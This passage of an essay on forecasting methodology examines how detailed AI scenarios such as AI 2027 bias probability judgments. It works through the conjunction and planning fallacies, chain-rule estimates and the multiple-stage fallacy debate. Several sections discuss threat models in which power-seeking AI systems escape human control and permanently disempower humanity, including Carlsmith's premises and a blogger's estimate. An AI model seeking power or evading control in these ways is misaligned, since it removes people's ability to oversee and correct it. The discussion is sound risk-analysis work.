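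Adding a cause raises a story's apparent likelihood most when the cause is plausible but would not have come to mind unprompted. This may be why the effect was smaller for oil, since a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above drug addiction. The share was 50% when the option added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police.

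*AI 2027* gives causes of this kind throughout. For example, the rivalry with China explains why the leading company might keep developing its AIs after they start to look dangerous. Such explanations make the events easier to believe, but each explanation is also another claim that has to be true for the storyline to happen.

People can overestimate a story's probability without committing the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a story has three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. A reader who gives the whole story a 70% chance has correctly rated it less likely than any single step, but the right figure is about 51%. Tversky and Kahneman report that earlier experiments, including Bar-Hillel's 1973 study of compound events, found that people generally overestimate conjunctions in this way. This is probably the more common mistake with long storylines, since few readers would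 say outright that a story with forty steps is more likely than its ending.

### Could people have misread the questions?

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this research don't violate probability theory. On a strict frequency view, a one-off event such as a diplomatic break has no probability, so no judgment about it can violate the theory. Another objection is that "probable" can mean "plausible" in conversation, and that a short option next to a longer one may seem to exclude whatever the longer one adds.

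The best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The language objection is somewhat persuasive here, because some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman tested several such readings. When they reworded the short option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, 57% of students still rated the longer description as more probable. They also asked doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. In a follow-up question, 60 of 62 doctors said they hadn't assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

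In a game that did not use the word "probable", students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a coloured die. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that was just another option with an extra colour at the start, so the shorter one would have won whenever theirs did. This also answers much of Gigerenzer's objection, because it is a mistake to choose a bet that can never do better than another and sometimes does worse, whatever "probability" means for one-off events.

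Wording changes how many people make the mistake. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did so. The share fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think counts make it easier to see that one group is inside the other, while critics think counts make it clear that the question is about numbers rather than plausibility. Either way, it seems sensible to ask about storylines in counts. For example, out of 1,000 possible futures, in how many does AI research become fully automated by 2030, and in how many of those has China also stolen the leading model?

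The two psychologists designed their problems to produce the error, so the high error rates, such as the 85% in the Linda problem, are not estimates of how often people make this mistake in everyday life.

### How a realistic date ends up near the best case

Research on the planning fallacy is closer to the problem of dating a storyline, because it studies people who expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar ones ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year thesis. Each student gave a realistic date, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could:

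| Date | Average days from the survey | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Realistic | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | – |

The average realistic date was less than a third of the way from the best case to the worst. The averages leave out four students who hadn't finished when the records ended, so the true average delay was longer.

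Fewer than half of the students finished even by their worst-case date, which no sensible reading of "as poorly as it possibly could" allows for. Their realistic dates weren't necessarily mistaken, though. Durations tend to be right-skewed, so a realistic date can be close to the best case. If the students were giving their single most likely date, it might not even be a mistake that only 30% finished on time.

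The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (a correlation of 0.77). Using the worst-case dates instead would have removed most of the average bias, but the typical error for an individual student would have been about the same, at 23 days. So a forecaster can't fix an optimistic storyline just by replacing it with a pessimistic one.

To see how people arrive at such dates, Buehler and colleagues then recorded 78 students thinking aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about relevant past experience. The students were 84% sure of their dates, but 44% met them. In another study, students were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their predictions, which suggests they weren't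 simply trying to make a good impression.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked students to write either a best-case, a worst-case or a realistic scenario of how they would complete an assignment. Independent raters scored the scenarios for optimism from 1 to 10. The realistic ones averaged 7.4, much closer to the best cases at 8.5 than to the worst cases at 2.7. The realistic scenarios mentioned half a problem on average, and the worst cases nearly six.

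After writing, the students predicted when they would actually finish. Those who had just described a disaster were about as optimistic as the others. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it. None expected to miss it, but 20% missed it.

The students had some reason to rate their worst-case scenarios as implausible, because a story with six specific problems comes true only if all six happen. But they were wrong to conclude that nothing would delay them just because those problems probably wouldn't all happen. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that scenarios make an outcome seem likelier if it comes from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, than if it can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing, even when the two are equally probable. A writer who leaves out every unlikely obstacle has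 written something close to a best case, but its date seems realistic because each step does.

Asking for more stories didn't help much. In a second experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues had students describe three ways the work might go. Only the first story, which was the most optimistic, helped explain the final prediction. On average, students expected to finish 1.8 days before the deadline and finished 1.0 days before it. Their third stories, which they had set aside, were nearly correct, with an average of 0.9 days.

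Wishful thinking seems to be part of the reason. In a fourth experiment, students wrote about filing their tax returns. Among those who wrote a pessimistic story, students who considered it plausible were no less optimistic than students who considered it implausible.

*Backward planning*, a later paper on prediction, lists further studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Staff at an AI company who forecast their own next model are in much the same position as the students, but outside forecasters are not. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish, the observers' dates were too late. Forecasters who dread superintelligence also have no obvious reason to want it early. The habit of writing a plan without obstacles could still affect outsiders, but their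 motive to defend the plan may be weaker or may push in the opposite direction.

### Readers of other people's stories

Most people who come across an AI storyline didn't write it. In their last experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues gave the tax stories to 98 new students, who each read one and predicted when its writer had really filed. The students also saw the writer's instructions, so they knew that the researchers had asked for an optimistic or pessimistic story and chosen the filing date in it.

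The stories influenced them anyway. Readers of optimistic stories predicted, on average, that the writer had filed 21.6 days before the deadline, while readers of pessimistic stories predicted 6.4 days. Among the writers whose actual filing dates the researchers could find, those with optimistic stories had filed 10.9 days early and those with pessimistic stories 13.4 days early. Readers' predictions therefore erred in the direction of the story they had read. The story's plausibility affected their predictions much less than whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

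This is a reason to doubt that labeling a storyline a "recommendation" or "fast case" is enough to stop readers from treating it as a forecast. It also suggests that one story can bias readers in two ways. *AI 2027* could make them expect AGI too early because its timeline is fast, and make them too sure of catastrophe because its better-known ending is catastrophic. The effect would probably be smaller for AI scenarios, though, because readers of *AI 2027* can look up other forecasts, whereas the students had little else to go on.

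Applying these findings to AI scenarios is an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman tested one-sentence forecasts, and the planning studies were about schoolwork, tax returns and other everyday tasks. Neither body of research shows how strongly a long, well-written story about AI affects its readers, or whether the effect lasts.

### When the probabilities add up to more than 100%

One might hope to avoid these problems by publishing several storylines. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, give a reason to expect a different problem. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A, and B is the alternative, then

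judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description, or listing separate ways it could come true, usually increases its support. Unpacking an event therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. This gives a detailed account of how Plan A succeeds an advantage over the bare statement "the plan fails", which is another reason to write stories in which it fails.

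AGI could arrive by 2032, between 2033 and 2045, or later (including never). If each possibility has a support of 3 when considered separately, a person who judges the first against "not by 2032" should give the alternative a support of 6 and arrive at 33%. But because "not by 2032" is vague, it might get a support of only 4, which raises the judged probability to 3/7, or 43%. If the same thing happens with the other two possibilities, the three probabilities add up to 129%.

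The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect in exercises with political experts, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When the experts broke the future down into scenarios, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes rose to a total of more than 100%. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, open-minded experts, who were otherwise the best forecasters, were especially prone to this. Apparently, people who can imagine many different outcomes are more easily persuaded by each one.

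Dividing each probability by the total brings the sum back to 100%, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the most detailed scenario. If a detailed scenario gets 60% and two sketchy ones get 40% each, rescaling gives 43%, 29% and 29%. The detailed scenario is still ahead, even if only because someone spent more time on it. It would be fairer to describe all three in similar detail before asking for probabilities.

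Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A forecaster who thinks a storyline has a 30% chance of failing at some point may therefore not give it a 70% chance of coming true when asked directly, so asking both questions is useful.

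Considering several scenarios doesn't reliably make people less confident in their predictions either. In their review of earlier work, Newby-Clark and colleagues noted that people became less confident when they wrote the alternative scenarios themselves, but more confident when researchers supplied them. Readers of a published set also get their scenarios from someone else.

### When a story should change a reader's mind

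Supporters of scenarios can interpret the Istanbul experiment differently. No forecaster there saw both questions, so none of them rated the longer story likelier than the shorter one. The group that read about Poland may have learned of a danger the others had overlooked. If so, the 0.14% was too low because the forecasters who gave it had failed to imagine how a break in relations might come about. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

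Stories can be useful for thinking about unfamiliar futures. Someone who has never thought about how AI could escape human control may give that outcome a very low probability simply because no route comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

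A reader who learns from a story should raise her probability for the general outcome, but the story itself must remain less likely than that outcome. Suppose she gives an AI catastrophe by 2035 a 5% chance, then reads a storyline and realises that she had ignored the routes that run through a race between two countries. If she thinks those routes add 4 percentage points, her estimate rises to 9%. The storyline, with its named companies and dated events, is just one of very many versions of such a race, which together account for only 4 points. She might reasonably give it far less than 0.1%, even though reading it nearly doubled her estimate of the danger.

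## Estimating the probability of a whole chain

A reader can estimate how likely a storyline is by breaking it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the results. The estimate will be misleading if the steps are vague or unnecessary, if they share a cause, or if the same ending can come about another way.

In one invented storyline, governments start to worry about secret AI projects, and their diplomats meet in Geneva in March 2029 to discuss them. By the end of 2030, the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have each passed a law that requires owners of AI chips to report where the chips are. Together the reports form a register of nearly all the AI chips in the world.

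### Choosing the steps

The forecaster should word each step so that somebody could later judge it true or false. "Japan takes chip tracking seriously" is too vague. "By 31 December 2030, Japan has passed a law requiring anyone who owns more than 1,000 AI chips to report their location" is much better, although the forecaster still has to say which chips count.

The forecaster then removes any steps that the ending doesn't need. If the five governments could pass their laws without meeting in Geneva, the meeting doesn't belong in an estimate of whether the register will exist, even though it is part of the story. Including it at a 50% chance would wrongly cut the estimate by up to half.

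That leaves five laws. Suppose the forecaster gives each an 80% chance of passing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

### Looking for shared causes

The laws are probably not independent. The chain rule requires conditional probabilities, but the forecaster estimated 80% for Japan without knowing what the other four governments had done. If those four had already passed their laws, Japan would be more likely to pass one too.

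It is hard to guess directly how much more likely. An easier method is to look for a single fact that would change most of the estimates, such as how well the major powers are getting on. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative, in which case each law has a 95% chance, or uncooperative, in which case each has a 65% chance. Each law still has an 80% chance overall. If the laws are independent within each kind of world, then

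P(all five laws) = 0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.65^5 ≈ 44%.

The same result comes from working through the laws one by one:

| Law | Chance on its own | Chance given all earlier laws | Chance of all laws so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| China | 80% | 83% | 66% |
| Taiwan | 80% | 85% | 57% |
| South Korea | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Japan | 80% | 90% | 44% |

Each new law is evidence that the world is cooperative. After four laws, the probability of a cooperative world has risen from 50% to 82%, so Japan's chance is 0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 65%, or about 90%. Multiplying five 80%s together in effect ignores this evidence.

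In a storyline about AI, the shared cause might be relations between the United States and China, the supply of chips, or whether current training methods keep working. For a rough calculation, two or three possible outcomes for one of these causes are usually enough.

If the forecaster knows nothing about how the five laws depend on each other, the chance that all five pass could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. The upper limit is the same as for three such steps, but the lower limit falls from 40% to 0%, because there might always be exactly one government that refuses to pass its law, with each of the five refusing 20% of the time. Something like this might happen if the last country without a law could attract all the companies that wanted to hide their chips. The range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it shows that 33% isn't a neutral answer for someone who is unsure about dependence,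 because that figure assumes the laws are independent.

### Event trees in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in estimating the risk of rare accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, used event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works, including the electric power supply and the emergency cooling. Each path through the tree is a chain, and the chain rule gives its probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a melted core gives the total risk, which the study put at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

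Critics argued that the study had missed many common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if one time in 1,000 a fire cuts the power to both, they fail together about eleven times as often, even though each pump is still only 1% likely to fail. A common-cause failure occurred in March 1975, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment.

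The study made some allowance for shared causes, partly by choosing a value between the probability calculated for independent failures and the one calculated for failures that always happen together. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission criticised this method and concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Unlike a single storyline, the engineers' tree covered many routes to the same accident, but that didn't prevent errors from causes shared by several branches.

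### Adding other routes and checking the total

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of modelling a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry adds that both models are simplifications, since real disasters can combine the two.

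The chip register could also come about in more than one way. Chip makers might build tracking into the chips themselves, which would produce the register even if some of the laws failed. Suppose they do this in 20% of the futures in which at least one law fails. The chance of a register is then

44% + 56% × 20% ≈ 56%.

The storyline with five laws still has only a 44% chance. The 20% applies only to futures in which the chain has failed, because applying it to the other futures too would count some registers twice.

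Finally, the forecaster should compare the total with a direct estimate of the same event, preferably one written down before doing any multiplication. Suppose she first gave a register a 55% chance, then got 33% by multiplying the five 80% probabilities. It would be better to look for the cause of the gap than to split the difference. In this case the shared cause accounts for about 12 points and the other route for about 11, so her first guess was close to the corrected figure. If a large gap remains after such a search, either number could be wrong.

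### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of this method on AI is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

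The argument is about what he calls APS systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It also makes plans and carries them out, and it understands the world well enough to see what it could gain from power over people. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The table gives Carlsmith's probabilities beside those of some of the people who reviewed the report:

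| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
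| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 95% | 80% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 30% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Carlsmith considered most of the difficulties above. He warned that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so may underestimate how correlated the premises are. He called the 5% a lower bound, because AI could also seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for those. He also conceded that the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. Readers could interpret "much harder" and "strong incentives", for example, in different ways.

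As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He lowered the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumed strong incentives, the kind of adjustment the chain rule requires. He didn't think the agreement proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

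He also acknowledged that the figure was unstable. Low and high guesses for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The second premise gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if they are feasible. Critics have sometimes misread this as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents at all. The remaining 20% mostly covers futures in which other kinds of AI do the same work, such as a collection of specialised systems that don't together form a strategic planner. Carlsmith also noted that people might build APS systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity, so the premise could be false even if somebody did try. The 80% may still have been too low, since three of the four sets of reviewers'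 figures in the table have 90%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two, the other four would have multiplied to only 9.9%, so he must have raised at least one of those or given more weight to other routes. By the same calculation, anyone today who thinks the first two premises are practically settled and accepts Carlsmith's original figures for the rest should put the risk at about 10%.

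In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith also discusses what to do when an argument and a gut feeling disagree. He recalls accepting the case for worrying about AI without feeling worried, and taking this as a sign that the case might be weak. He has since given his gut feeling less weight, partly because people find it hard to feel the reality of anything very different from their present lives, even when they expect it. He compares this with soldiers who know in the abstract that a war will be terrible. As a consistency check, he adds that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. A reader who puts AI catastrophe at 5% but expects to be at 10% within a few years should raise the 5% now.

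### What the reviewers changed

Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on the first and last premises, but his total was six times as high. Most of the difference came from two premises that he rated about twice as likely: that safe systems would be difficult to build, and that a serious failure would grow into a permanent loss of control. A few moderate disagreements can compound into a very large one when they all go in the same direction. Lifland also put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, which leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for routes outside this chain.

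Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He may have been counting other routes, or his answers to the separate premises may have been too low. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated about one in five million, mainly because he gave very low probabilities to two premises, that safe systems would be much harder to build and that any loss of power would be permanent.

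In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the three-premise version and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought this was somewhat too low, partly because dangerous systems might get out in ways the premises don't cover, such as accidental deployment, and partly because he believes estimating in stages lowers the estimate.

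Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, instead lowered the total. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. He regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics, but replacing their 40% for it with his 95% would raise their total only to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems would do enormous damage and whether people could stop them afterwards.

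Their median for the whole argument was 1%, although their medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%. These figures can differ without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions, one with 90% and 10%, one with 10% and 90%, and one with 10% and 10%. The median for each question is 10%, and multiplying the two gives 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. It is therefore safer to multiply each forecaster's answers before combining them across forecasters.

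The superforecasters' other answers show how much the wording of a step matters. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then. Carlsmith notes that the two definitions differ, so the answers are compatible, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies the gap.

### When the inputs are uncertain

Forecasters are usually unsure of the probabilities they multiply. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), an entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, argues that "means are misleading" when this uncertainty is very large. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's argument that took the invention of AGI for granted and had no 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. When he asked for the risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

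Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, he randomly picked a survey answer to each question and multiplied the answers together. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. He presented the geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate, though he cared more about the spread than about any single number.

The results are lopsided because one low estimate can make the product very small, and no high estimate can offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of about 1%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change it. Bates is right about this effect and right that people tend to overlook it, but it doesn't follow that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%.

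The chip register's five laws have a 77% chance of all passing in a cooperative world and a 12% chance in an uncooperative one. The right probability for a single bet or decision is the ordinary mean of those figures, 44%, not their geometric mean, 30%. If the forecaster charged $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if all five laws pass, she would expect to pay out $44 per ticket on her own beliefs.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme answers. For Kokotajlo's 65% and Thorstad's 0.00002%, it is about 0.04%, while the ordinary mean is 32.5%. A reader who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary mean.

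Whether multiplying the means of the separate steps gives the right overall mean is another matter. If X is the uncertain probability of one step and Y is that of the next step given the first, then

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is positive if Y tends to be high in the same worlds as X, and zero if the two are unrelated. Bates drew each answer separately, so the covariance in his simulation should be close to zero, and the mean of the 5,000 results should be close to 18.7%, but he reports a simple average of perhaps around 15%. For the chip laws, the covariance is positive because good relations make every law more likely, so multiplying the means gives an estimate that is too low, 33%.

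Bates acknowledges that his method breaks down when the inputs are correlated. They may well be, since a person who thinks safe AI will be easy to build may also think an unsafe one will be easy to contain. Drawing the answers separately mixes one person's optimism with another's pessimism. Drawing all of a respondent's answers together would preserve the correlation.

If the simulated spread is a fair picture of what people don't know, the low median means that further evidence will probably lower the estimated risk, but has a small chance of raising it enormously. Bates concludes that funders should spend more on finding out whether this is a high-risk or a low-risk world, and should prepare separate plans for each. In his results, the most useful thing to learn about an out-of-control AI was whether people could contain it. Until someone learns that, decisions about how much to spend on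 precautions should use the mean, because the rare high-risk worlds account for most of the expected harm.

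## The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people who split an event into stages and multiply the probabilities usually get a figure much too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His critics reply that multiplying is correct and that only careless forecasters go wrong. Both sides accept the chain rule, but they disagree about whether people can estimate conditional probabilities well enough for the product to be informative.

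### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is an estimate by Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting American elections. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%.

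By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied only 25%. Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), thinks Silver probably judged the later stages as they looked in August. He argues that Silver should have imagined what he would believe about Trump and Republican voters after watching Trump win for months.

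Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should do this still don't update enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one. The markets' 75% meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Anyone who had given those two figures in August 2015 would have sounded overconfident, even with a note that the figures were conditional on four earlier victories.

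People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. Suppose an event is really 90% likely and somebody splits it into 20 stages. The stages have to average about 99.5%, but a cautious reader may give each one 95%, which makes the product 36%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages until the reader's own numbers produce it. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* makes a similar complaint, that Silver's choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump 6% and eight would have given him 0.4%.

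The last part of Yudkowsky's argument is that forecasters overlook other routes to an outcome, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. He didn't think this had much effect on Silver's estimate. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) argued that it was one of the problems, because Silver had assumed without much justification that losing any stage would end Trump's chances. Trump lost the Iowa caucuses and still won the nomination.

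### How wrong was the 2%?

An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, so the nomination doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, but it is evidence that he was. If a reader had thought 2% and 12% equally likely to be the right figure, the nomination would make 12% six times as likely as 2%. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion page, quotes Silver as saying that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

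Conditioning properly on the first four stages explains only part of that gap. If each of those stages had a 50% chance, and a candidate who survived them had a 75% chance, the overall probability would be 0.5^4 × 75%, or about 4.7%. Reaching 10–15% also requires higher probabilities for the first four stages, averaging about 60–67% each.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam check the estimate by adding up the candidates' chances. They argue that each of the 17 candidates faced much the same obstacles, but if each had a 1.6% chance, the total would be 27%, when it should be 100% because somebody had to win. This is a useful test, but it doesn't strictly show an inconsistency, because Silver could have given other candidates better odds at each stage. He would then have needed a reason to rate the leader in the polls below them. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thought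 that clear signs had pointed to Trump for a long time and accepted Silver's statement that he hadn't built a real statistical model. On that account, the main mistake was to ignore the polls, which a forecaster could have done without dividing the forecast into stages.

Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion. He says he has never reasoned this way and calls it "a doomed methodology" because even Silver couldn't make it work. One bad estimate by a good forecaster is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when the forecaster admits he didn't use his usual methods.

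### In defence of multiplying

Defenders of the method jokingly call the belief that the chain rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". If every stage is necessary and every probability is properly conditional, the product is correct, however small it is. They argue that the term "multiple-stage fallacy" has done some harm, because people use it to dismiss any estimate with several stages instead of saying which stage is unnecessary or which probability is too low.

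*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a middle position. It argues that estimates made in stages are systematically too low, but mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are correlated. It also argues that critics overstate the importance of routes to an outcome that bypass some of the stages. For example, most AI catastrophes would probably satisfy all of the premises in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI.

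According to the post, people often estimate something in stages because someone else thinks it much more likely than they do. Its main point is that success in the early stages is then evidence for the other person's whole view of the world, including parts the forecaster can't reconstruct. The post compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days. On the fourth day, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if her reasons seem as good as ever.

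A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of six stages has a 50% chance, but gives a 20% chance that a rival's view is right and each stage has a 95% chance. Then

P(all six) = 0.8 × 0.5^6 + 0.2 × 0.95^6 ≈ 16%.

Her own view alone gives 1.6%, so nearly all of the 16% comes from the possibility that she is wrong about how the world works. If she sees four stages succeed, her credence in the rival's view should rise from 20% to about 77%, and she should give the fifth stage an 84% chance. Few people who give the fifth stage a 50% chance, assuming the first four succeed, have imagined changing their minds that much.

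The post is less convincing when it turns to evidence. Its author compared the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers and found that 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive, but warned readers to put almost no trust in this. The result suggests that people who give one premise a high probability tend to do the same for the others, but it doesn't show that any of them conditioned badly. The post also cites a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If such a reasoner assumes that the first *n* statements from a simple procedure are true, its probability for the next one approaches 100% as *n* grows. The theorem applies to the limit of a very long series, so it gives no figure for a forecast with five or six stages. The author also admits to having seen no good evidence that staged estimates are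 too low in practice.

### Cryonics and conversion rates

Jeff Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky, who had called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In the post, Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that a company would preserve his body at a very low temperature after he died and somebody would later revive him.

Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had left out physical revival because he gave it less than a 0.1% chance, which left one main route, scanning the brain and running it as a simulation. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work, had chosen a threshold before doing the calculation, and would have signed up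 if the result had been above it.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen all the earlier stages succeed, and he thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that his first version had included so many categories of "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of stopping the plan. He corrected this, but Yudkowsky still thought the list of stages was a trick.

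Kaufman's best argument for the method is that businesses use it all the time. To predict how many visitors to its website will buy something, a company estimates what fraction will go from each page to the next and multiplies the fractions. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a website may have thousands of visitors, so the company can measure each conditional probability, such as the fraction of those who reached the third page that went on to the fourth. Forecasters have no such record for the invention of AGI. The example shows that the method works when the conditional probabilities come from data, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that people are bad at estimating them from imagination.

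### Is it enough to say "conditional"?

In a more recent exchange about AI, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI. He gave a 90% chance that people will eventually build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the AIs down after a near miss, and 80% that they could then defeat humanity.

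He knew about the fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He also thought his case differed from Silver's. A candidate who has won three stages will probably win the rest, but a misaligned AI that has given no warning may still fail to kill everyone.

Harms, the MIRI researcher who criticised the smoothness of *AI 2027*, replied that calling the probabilities "conditional" isn't enough. The blogger had also appealed to the "outside view" on each step, meaning a general sense of how uncertain such things are. Harms objected that each stage describes a specific and unusual world, so a forecaster has to think about that world instead of relying on a general sense of uncertainty. In the stage about better methods, for example, ordinary training has already failed, so researchers probably understand AI less well than the blogger now believes, and their other methods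 are more likely to fail too. Raising that stage's probability from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%.

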